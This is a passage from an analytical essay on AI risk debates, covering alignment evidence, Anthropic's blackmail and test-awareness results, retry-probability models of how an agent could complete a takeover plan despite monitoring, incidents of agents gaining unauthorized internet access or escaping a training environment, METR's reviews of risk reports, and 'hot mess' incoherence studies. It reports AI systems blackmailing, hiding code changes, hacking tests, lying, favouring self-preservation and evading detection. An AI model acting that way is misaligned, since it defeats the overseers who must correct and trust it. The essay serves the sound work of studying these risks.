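Yudkowsky himself supplied the rule for answering it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He tells of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof of a woman's guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Spee noticed this because he saw many trials, while anyone who attended only one would have heard only half of the reasoning.

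Probability theory rules this out. If *H* is a claim and *E* is something that one might observe, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The vertical bar means "given that". Under the equation, one's belief beforehand must equal the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing *E* would raise confidence in *H*, failing to see it must lower that confidence.

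Suppose someone gives even odds that developers control their models poorly. They think frequent errors have a probability of 0.9 if control is poor and 0.6 if it is good, since even well-controlled models can lack skill. If they then see frequent errors, their belief in poor control becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent

If they see few errors instead, the probabilities to use are 0.1 and 0.4, and the belief becomes

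(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20 percent

Frequent errors add only ten points because this person mostly expected them. Few errors would be more surprising, so they take away thirty. The numbers are made up, but in general, the more confidently someone expected errors, the less seeing them should raise their confidence in their theory, and the more an absence of errors should lower it.

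Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of breaking this rule. They write that the two neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable models would be so easy to make friendly, and that they have treated every new result as compatible with their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behavior is weak evidence because developers train so hard for it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, would lead a person to share food. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody has trained the coworker over thousands of rounds to look generous, and we know a great deal about why people share food. Still, anyone who discounts good behavior as evidence needs to specify what would count against their view.

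Someone can consistently discount a low number of visible errors as evidence of good control if developers would remove the errors people can see whether or not they had any deeper control. The probability of seeing few errors might then be 0.7 under poor control and 0.8 under good control.

| What the person assumes | Chance of few errors if control is poor | Chance of few errors if control is good | Belief in poor control after frequent errors | Belief in poor control after few errors |
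|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend mostly on control | 10% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Developers remove visible errors in either case | 70% | 80% | 60% | 47% |

On the second assumption, frequent errors still raise the belief to 60 percent, while few errors barely lower it. Someone can therefore treat errors as evidence of poor control and their absence as almost no evidence against it, but only if they expected few errors all along, with a probability of 75 percent in this example. Alexander can claim he did, because he predicted in 2022 that OpenAI would clean up its chatbot. Someone can't claim this if they predicted that the errors would persist and switched to the second assumption when that prediction failed.

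Several researchers who worry about AI have become more positive about current models. MIRI's memo opens with a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that they had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI. Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early models with heavy reinforcement learning had shown worrying signs, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strong tendency to hack test cases and o3's frequent lies, but that the problem "increasingly looks solvable." He also cautioned, in a passage that Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes, that the problem was not yet solved. Evan Hubinger, also now at Anthropic, had raised the possibility in 2023 that Bing's failures would be harder to remove from larger models. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned."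 Neither Leike nor Hubinger has withdrawn his concern about more powerful systems.

### Faults that developers can measure, and faults they can't

The second assumption in the table needs its own evidence. If developers remove only the faults they can measure, the measured rate will exaggerate their progress. Suppose a model has 100 kinds of fault and tests cover 60 of them. Developers who remove 55 of those 60 will report a fall of 92 percent, but the true number will have fallen by 55 percent, and 40 of the 45 kinds that remain will be untested.

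Anthropic's blackmail results show how this can happen. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test sharply reduced blackmail but might not carry over to different situations. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero this way but did worse than later models in cases that looked unlike the test. Perfect scores began with Haiku 4.5, but at least that model's score is weak evidence, because Haiku often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic declined to give full results for this reason in the document it published with the model, which Willison quotes. It suspected that Haiku also noticed the test without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent behavior in a real emergency.

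Anthropic's researchers later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and described four other kinds of failure. An agent might alter records, hide a change to code, mislabel a transcript, or coach a person acting on its behalf. These faults may have existed all along in situations that the blackmail tests did not cover.

Other results from Anthropic suggest that developers have some control over what AI does. Its researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's values, stories about AIs that behave well, and conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. None of this material concerned blackmail. Anthropic reported that the training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in early experiments and that the model also improved on tests the researchers had held back. This is much better evidence of control than a perfect score on a familiar test,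 because training the model to advise other people improved its own conduct.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found improvement that greater skill can't easily explain. In one experiment, models took over a task in which misbehavior had already begun. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior in about 94 percent of cases, compared with about 58 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted its behavior better than its size did, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because of more recent safety training. Developers had made much less progress on getting models to report misbehavior. Most models told the user about the earlier misbehavior less than 10 percent of the time, and even the best, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in only about 48 percent of cases.

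Measured faults are evidence about other faults to the extent that the two are correlated. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of good behavior tended to do well on others. If this holds more widely, a fall in the measured faults is a reason to expect fewer of the unmeasured ones. The exception was self-preservation, where higher scores were correlated with lower scores for alignment in general. This exception matters because an AI's resistance to being switched off is central to MIRI's fears.

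*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests that only examine a model's answers to questions cannot detect some faults. Two models can give the same acceptable answers to every question, yet a single further step of training, even on harmless data, can make one of them misbehave badly while leaving the other's behavior unchanged. The proof shows that such fragile models can exist, not that companies' training tends to produce them. Testers could look for the problem by training a copy of a model further and testing it again.

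Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Decker, an economics blogger, had compared AI safety to aviation safety, in which engineers have no grand theory of crashes and simply fix metal fatigue and other problems as they turn up. Alexander asked whether this method would work on Decker himself. He imagined Decker enslaved by slow, dim demons who beat him for every mistake and escape attempt, and who conclude from his good behavior that they can safely make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. Beatings would teach a person to wait, but metal doesn't learn when inspectors are looking, so fewer cracks mean safer planes. If something can tell when it is being watched, a fall in its bad behavior could mean that it behaves better or that it has become better at not getting caught.

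The story assumes that the captive wants to escape, and Decker doubts that AI does. Alexander offers some support for the assumption by citing incidents in which agents cheated on tests and tried to hide it. He also mentions research in which misbehavior learned from flawed training tasks mostly stayed within similar tasks, and calls this "great news". This finding weakens his own case, since he fears that bad habits from training will spread.

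### Telling the two explanations apart

Developers could settle part of this dispute by predicting how a model will behave before they train it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a forecaster can predict how often a model will show a given fault after training. The forecaster gets a definition of the fault, a few sample questions that probe for it, a description of 1,000 training examples, the training settings, and how often the model shows the fault before training. The settings are ones that a developer who had never heard of the fault would plausibly choose. Accurate forecasts for faults that nobody was trying to fix would be strong evidence against MIRI's view that developers can only patch problems by trial and error. MIRI's view would look much stronger if forecasters did no better than assuming no change.

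*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, proposes another method, in which companies keep their old models and retest them whenever better tests appear. Suppose the tests of 2024 found 60 kinds of fault in a model, and those of 2026 find 90 in the same model. The model hasn't changed, so the earlier tests must have missed at least a third of its kinds of fault. If the tests of 2028 then find only 91, testers are probably close to finding everything that tests of this sort can find. An old model also can't learn to evade tests invented after it was trained. EleutherAI regards less misbehavior as good news but far from a guarantee, and retesting would show roughly how reassuring it is.

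Even excellent results would not convince Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would be safe. They argue that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to resist correction, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can still notice and correct problems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI built to follow instructions safely can have many flaws in its motives without causing disaster, whereas an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can might not be safe with even one.

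Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confidently applying lessons from language models to superintelligence, since a new design might share little with present ones. By that reasoning, the good behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence about a superintelligent AI, and so are MechaHitler and the invented precedents. Those cases do count against the view that making AI behave is easy, which is the view Yudkowsky and Soares use them to challenge. Their further claim that everyone will die depends on their theory about how training shapes an AI's goals, which present errors can support only modestly.

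## Unreliability as a barrier to AI takeover: Witkin, Skorburg and METR

By 2026 models were solving open problems in mathematics and finishing software tasks that take a person a week, so it was hard to call them incapable. Skeptics who still thought AI too weak to be dangerous began to point to its unreliability instead. They grant that a model can sometimes do remarkable things, but argue that it fails too often to carry out a takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.

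### Slow adoption, and the stronger claim built on it

Narayanan and Kapoor made the gap between capability and reliability a central part of "AI as Normal Technology", their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a laboratory invents a method, other people have to build products with it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm, as in a hospital, because an impressive demonstration doesn't show that a system will work every day.

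The essay also argued that there are many ways to control an AI besides aligning it or having a person approve each action. Engineers can audit the system, monitor it, limit what it can access, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong.

Critics mostly attacked the forecast of slow adoption. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", replied that professionals such as doctors were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, whether or not hospitals have adopted it.

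An unreliable AI might still be able to take over even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption. A company adopts an agent only if its benefits outweigh the harm from its errors, so it would soon get rid of a bookkeeping agent that ruined one ledger in ten. But a thief who used an agent to guess passwords could put up with 999 failures in 1,000, as long as nobody traced the attempts. To argue from slow adoption that we are safe from takeover, a skeptic must also assume that failures would stop an AI's attempt to gain power much as they stop a company from buying a product.

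Narayanan and Kapoor offered part of that premise. They argued that an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it control over anything consequential, so one that lacked common sense would fail early. Their argument is reasonable for access that people grant deliberately, but it doesn't cover access an agent gets by accident or by breaking in.

### Witkin's case from failed office work

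Nathan Witkin makes the stronger claim in *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026). He starts by asking why very capable models have had little visible effect on the economy. He cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which found that AI agents increased coding activity by 180 percent but product releases by only 30 percent, and had no appreciable effect on how much people used the resulting apps. Witkin thinks a large part of the explanation is that people can't trust AI's work without checking it. He also cites a February study, which found that 68 percent of the agents companies had deployed took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

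His main evidence comes from recent benchmarks that imitate real work more closely than most. The table gives the best results he reports for six of them.

| Benchmark | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Banking | Helping bank customers, using a library of 698 documents | 37% of tasks; 21% when the agent must succeed four times out of four |
| TaxBench | Tax questions from real clients | 78%; 29% when it must succeed five times out of five |
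| Human-in-Loop-Bench | Programming and database tasks with essential information missing | 29%, with three tries |
| SusVibes | Programming tasks where security matters | 73% of the code works; 29% is secure |
| LOCA-Bench | Office work with more and more material to keep track of | 96% with 8,000 tokens of material; 15% with 256,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long projects in fields such as banking and data science | 3% |

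These are poor results, especially on Human-in-Loop-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices that it lacks something and asks for it. In the benchmark's first published results, models succeeded within three tries on 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information, but on only 4 to 24 percent when some was missing. Most of the table's results come from GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and companies have released stronger models since. Witkin's claim about present unreliability therefore needs checking again, as does Brookings's description of glitchy agents.

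As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the average hides large differences between tasks. If the banking agent had the same 37 percent chance on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only about 2 percent of them (0.37⁴), not 21 percent. An agent that could build a plan mostly from tasks it nearly always gets right would do much better than its average suggests. (On TaxBench, 0.78⁵ is 29 percent, exactly the reported figure. Either the tasks are all about equally hard for the model, or somebody calculated the second figure from the first.)

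Witkin is much less sure that AI will stay unreliable. He writes that this is impossible to defend "with any real confidence", but gives several reasons to expect it. Benchmark scores have tended to rise steadily only while computing power grew exponentially, and limits on money and electricity may end that growth. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and he doubts it will carry over well to work without a clear right answer. Even where developers can define success, users disagree about what they want. Businesses also change, so an expensive round of training may be out of date before it is useful. He estimates that the effective computing power available for AI, counting gains in efficiency, grew about 10,000-fold in the four years after ChatGPT's release. He asks why anyone should expect AI to automate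 office work soon if it has stayed unreliable through that growth.

He then compares progress on two of the more realistic benchmarks, τ-bench Banking and Google DeepMind's FACTS, with progress on a broader index of AI ability. Scores on the two benchmarks rose more slowly, and he infers that reliability grows more slowly than capability. But both graphs show the average success rate on a single run, which Witkin himself treats as a measure of capability. They are better evidence that models improve more slowly at messy work than at tidy work. The index also includes τ-bench Banking. He also cites Rabanser and colleagues' tests of consistency, robustness and predictability, which support his conclusion more directly.

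Witkin gives particular weight to the Trump administration's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5. He expected it to make companies more cautious about building stronger models, and thought that office work could not be automated if later models reached only a few licensed users. Such restrictions could slow adoption considerably, but they would do less to prevent a takeover that began inside an AI company, where staff use unreleased models.

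He argues in a single sentence that if AI can't replace most office workers, it certainly won't string together the "thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions" that taking over the world would require.

The comparison has some merit, because a takeover would involve dealing with people, acting on incomplete information and coping with surprises, and present agents are bad at all three. But an AI that fails at most office jobs might still succeed at some route to power. Agents do best at software, and an AI that tried to gain power would presumably rely on what it did best. SusVibes also gives reason for concern, because if programmers use insecure code written by AI, attackers will have more weaknesses to exploit.

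### Does a takeover need success every time, or only once?

In "Will AI Harm Us? Part 2: The Case Against Doom" (October 2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg also treats unreliability as a barrier to takeover, arguing that every route to takeover needs reliable AI. But he expects the reliability gap to close and slower harms to grow. Taken alone, his argument is reassuring only until AI becomes reliable, and Witkin's reassurance also depends on AI staying unreliable.

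Both arguments depend on how much reliability a takeover would take. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each one. If it gets a single try at each step, all 50 must work the first time, and the chance of that is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001 percent

This is the calculation behind LeCun's formula, and it seems to be what Witkin has in mind. But now suppose that a failed try does no harm and the agent gets up to four tries at each step. It fails a step only if all four tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The chance of completing the plan becomes

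(1 − 0.2⁴)⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

The agent is no better at any step than it was before. All that has changed is that it can try again.

In reality, some failures would give the agent away. Suppose it can try as often as it likes, but each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the whole attempt, perhaps because someone notices and shuts the agent down. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds, *c* the chance that a failure is fatal to the plan, and *S* the chance of eventually getting past a step. The agent gets past the step if it succeeds now, or if it fails, survives the failure and succeeds later:

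*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1, *S* is about 97.6 percent, and the chance of getting through all 50 steps is about 29 percent. An agent that finished the plan without being stopped would fail an average of 12.5 times, so even a small risk per failure adds up.

The table shows the chance of completing the 50 steps for other values.

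| Chance that a try succeeds | 1% of failures are fatal | 10% are fatal | 50% are fatal | All are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 29% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 97% | 77% | 27% | 8% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |

If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the plan can be nearly hopeless or quite likely to work, depending on what happens after a failure. The argument from unreliability therefore depends on whether people notice failures and whether failures stop the agent from continuing. If nobody notices and the agent can continue, low reliability mainly slows the plan down.

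Catching failures also becomes less useful as agents get better. The agent in the last row fails only about once for every two times it completes the plan, so people have few failures to catch. Even if every failure ended the attempt, it would succeed 61 percent of the time. Unreliability protects people by making each step harder for the agent and by giving them more chances to see what it is doing, and they lose both protections as agents become more reliable.

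A failure can also be fatal because the agent doesn't notice it. Witkin's best evidence bears on this, since an agent that overlooks missing information in a programming task would probably overlook it in a takeover plot too. A reader of his essay replied that the answer to unreliable AI may be more AI. Software companies have always employed unreliable people, and they manage by having others test and review the work. Different models with little shared context could do the same for each other, and much faster, though the reader suspected that running so many was still too expensive.

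The same table shows how much a checker might help. Suppose an agent gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and a second model catches 90 percent of the mistakes and sends them back for another try. If any mistake it misses ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 29 percent of the time. If a third model catches 90 percent of what the second one missed, only 1 percent of mistakes get through, and the plan succeeds 88 percent of the time. But this assumes that the third model can spot mistakes the second can't. If all three are copies of the same model, they may all misunderstand the same thing, and then the third adds very little.

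The calculations make other simplifications that favor the agent. If it can't do one of the 50 steps at all, more tries won't help, and it has to find another route. Tries also take time, and a plan that depends on a stolen password fails if the owner changes it in the meantime. But the formula also ignores some advantages a real agent might have. It might choose steps that suit its strengths, and it could learn from each failure.

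The word "once" is also ambiguous. An AI that gained power people couldn't take back would need only one successful attempt, so people would have to stop every one. If each attempt had a 0.0014 percent chance of success, or about one in 70,000, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 70,000 independent attempts succeeded. But people would respond to the early failures by cutting off access, fixing the weaknesses they revealed and probably no longer running the model. Repetition helps an agent much more with small steps, such as searching for a flaw in a program, than with attempts that look like takeovers.

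A skeptic can also point out that an AI that had gained power would still have to keep computers, power stations and factories running without people's willing help. Witkin's demand for reliable office work seems fair at that stage. But by then, people might no longer be able to use the AI's failures to stop it.

Skorburg's claim that every route to takeover needs reliable AI is strongest for a plan that an AI carries out alone and in secret, and less convincing if people help. A small group trying to seize control of a country could use AI for planning, hacking and propaganda, check the results and discard the bad ones. People might also hand over power voluntarily and gradually as AI proved reliable. That route does need reliable AI, but it would become possible if the gap closed as Skorburg expects. Harms that build up slowly don't need a long chain of successes by any one system, so he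 can consistently expect them to grow while doubting a sudden takeover.

### How often people notice

Recent incidents give some idea of how quickly AI companies notice when an agent does something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking tests of hacking skill and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

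Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them that had gone unnoticed since January.

OpenAI was also slow to notice an intrusion. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a training environment and hacked OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

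None of these agents was attempting a takeover, and a hacking test is an unusual setting because the agents are assigned to break into things. The incidents also involved successful break-ins, while the table is about failed tries. But a company that misses successful intrusions into real systems has probably missed many failed ones. For some kinds of step, the chance that a failure ends the attempt may be closer to 1 percent than to 50 percent. Response time also matters, because finding an intrusion seven months later helps engineers prevent the next one but does little against a plan that takes a week.

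Companies can improve at this. After the January incident was discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No human staff could have read so much, so this is an example of AI making other AI easier to supervise. But the result is reassuring only to the extent that Claude reviewed the transcripts reliably, and it may share blind spots with the models that produced them.

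### Safety evaluators who rely on weakness

Evaluators who take AI takeover very seriously have also used a version of the skeptics' argument from weakness to explain why present models are probably safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risks from the company's own models. On misalignment in high-stakes settings, it claimed that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do harm without getting caught. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that if the models were misaligned, the company's safeguards would probably stop some of the harm. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk had risen from "very low" in February to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

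METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

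The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. Their conclusion that the models are too limited to be very dangerous supports the argument from weakness better than Witkin's benchmarks do, because they judged catastrophic risk directly instead of inferring it from office work.

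METR's judgment is also much narrower than Witkin's forecast about the foreseeable future, because it covers only models that existed in July 2026.

### What the judgment loses as models improve

That judgment had begun to go out of date before METR published it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Anthropic's August assessment could not cover the later ones. METR now favors repeated assessments of a whole company over a single assessment of each model at its public release. It tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described the trial in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Repeated assessments suit a judgment based on weakness, because such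 a judgment holds only until the next large improvement. Anthropic listed a related limitation in its August assessment, which was that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger.

It is also getting harder to show that a model is weak, because evaluators do this with tests that the model fails, and the best models now pass most of them. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company's judgment of their abilities rested largely on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. By August the best task-based tests had saturated too, and Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low",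 but with noticeably less conviction.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

While a model is weak, it also matters less that nobody knows how well the other protections work. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough to cause one, misaligned enough to try, and able to get past the safeguards. Suppose also that the chance of getting past the safeguards is 50 percent, and that evaluators can only place the chance of serious misalignment between 1 and 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and treating the three conditions as independent is a simplification.

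| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if the chance of misalignment is 1% | Risk if the chance of misalignment is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 7.5% |

In the first row, evaluators can call the risk low without settling how likely misalignment is. In the second row, the same uncertainty means the risk could be one in 400 or about one in 13. METR could agree with Anthropic in October even though it found the evidence on misalignment inadequate. Once models are capable enough, it could not reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

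For a similar reason, the absence of past catastrophes loses much of its value as evidence of safety. If a model hasn't caused a catastrophe because it wasn't able to, its record shows very little about whether its training or the company's monitoring would have prevented one. Developers can't use that record as evidence that a stronger model is safe. They need evidence about whether the safeguards and alignment training work, and they need to collect it while models are still too weak for a failure to be disastrous.

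How much time they have depends on how fast AI improves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four of its researchers reported on 11 weeks of work at the company. They estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

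Witkin could fairly object that benchmark scores measure capability, and that people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. But METR's finding is a problem for his argument even if AI is as unreliable as he thinks. People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant, so they can discard its failures and keep its successes. A failed research experiment usually wastes some time and computing power, which puts it near the favorable end of the retry table. Unreliable AI can therefore speed up the development of better AI, possibly including more reliable AI, long before anyone would trust it to run a bank's customer service. The Indian Express also quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

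Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of runaway AI progress who thought the published version was "missing too much." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and fears that such a feedback loop could produce AI able to overpower humanity, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

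## The "hot mess" experiments: are AI failures random or systematic?

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it fails at random or gets the same steps wrong every time. The difference matters because many people in AI safety fear an AI that works consistently toward the wrong result, while an AI that fails differently each time is more like an accident-prone machine. In 2026 a team mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship program tried to measure how much of models' error is random and how much is systematic.

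### The idea and the 2023 survey

The experiments grew out of an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), now at Anthropic. He thought that many fears about superintelligent AI rest on an untested assumption that a smarter machine will also be more coherent, meaning its behavior will serve one consistent goal. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage their own plans and want incompatible things, and he suspected that AI would be similar. He proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be, and called this the hot mess theory.

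To test it, he asked four acquaintances to list machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five other people ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and models, the coherence raters gave lower ranks to the entities that the intelligence raters considered smarter.

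This shows the beliefs of 11 scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He also acknowledged that smart creatures may only look less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions, in which case a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone.

Even if he was right, a less coherent agent could still be more dangerous. By his own rough formula, an agent's effectiveness is its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of ability that applies 80 percent of them brings 8 units to its goal, while one with 100 units that applies only 30 percent brings 30. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader argued similarly that a more capable agent needn't be more coherent to do harm. Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees,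 but far more powerful.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the five researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. (The word is statistical here and has nothing to do with prejudice.) Variance is how widely the separate results scatter around their own average. For squared error,

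error = bias² + variance

and the team defined incoherence as the part of the error that comes from scatter:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Every answer from either model is off by 2, so both have a squared error of 4.

| Model | Typical answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
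|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always too high | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Scattered evenly | 8, 12, 12, 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Averaging many answers from the scattered model would give 10. Averaging doesn't help with the other model, because its average is still 12.

Most real tasks don't have numerical answers, so the team adapted the measure to each one.

| Task | What the model did | What the team compared across runs |
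|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answered multiple-choice questions, on advanced science and general knowledge respectively | The probability it gave each option, or the option it chose |
| SWE-bench | Fixed 500 real problems in software projects | Which of the project's tests the new code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | Answered questions about AI safety, such as whether it would accept being switched off | How often it gave the answer that developers would want |
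| Optimization exercise | Moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function | How far from the lowest point it finished |

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The team did the work in the summer of 2025, so all of these are now several generations old. The team trained its own very small models for the optimization exercise.

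### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most consistent finding was that failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held for exam questions, software tasks and the optimization exercise. Results on the safety questions showed the same trend but were noisier. The charts for most of their multiple-choice versions include only the question sets with a noticeable trend, which may make the pattern look more regular than it was.

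Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

A critic on LessWrong offered another explanation for this. On some questions, short reasoning can plausibly lead to only one answer, while long reasoning can lead to several. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it. One of the team's own results also suggests that length isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons for unusually long without being told to is already struggling. In that case, long reasoning would be a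 sign of erratic errors, but cutting it short wouldn't prevent them.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) suggests how the scatter arises in agents. The study compared repeated runs by agents from 11 model families and found that successful runs at a task tended to use tools in similar ways. On tasks that an agent sometimes failed, it drifted from that pattern gradually, not because of a single early mistake. It took the wrong path fairly consistently on tasks that it always failed. So agents fail both randomly and systematically, and reducing either kind of failure could raise their success rate.

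The effect of model size is much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU, and their accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma3 models showed a similar split, while Meta's Llama3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions.

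The paper's abstract reports that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings." Two of those settings, the 2023 survey and the optimization exercise, whose largest model had about 5 million parameters, provide weak evidence about large language models. The results from large language models themselves are mixed. They do support the more limited claim in Hägele and colleagues' blog post about the study that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent.

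### How incoherence can rise as models improve

Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while both parts of the error shrink. The first two rows of this made-up example show a model improving at a task, and the third row shows a much harder task.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Newer model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
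| Newer model, harder task | 3 | 12 | 15 | 80% |

The newer model has a quarter of the older model's error and a tenth of its systematic error, but its incoherence is 80 percent rather than 50. On the harder task, its incoherence is also 80 percent, but its systematic error is 15 times as large. Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell the newer model's results on the two tasks apart.

When a result can only be pass or fail, part of this effect follows directly from the formula. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then

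error = 1 − *p*

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

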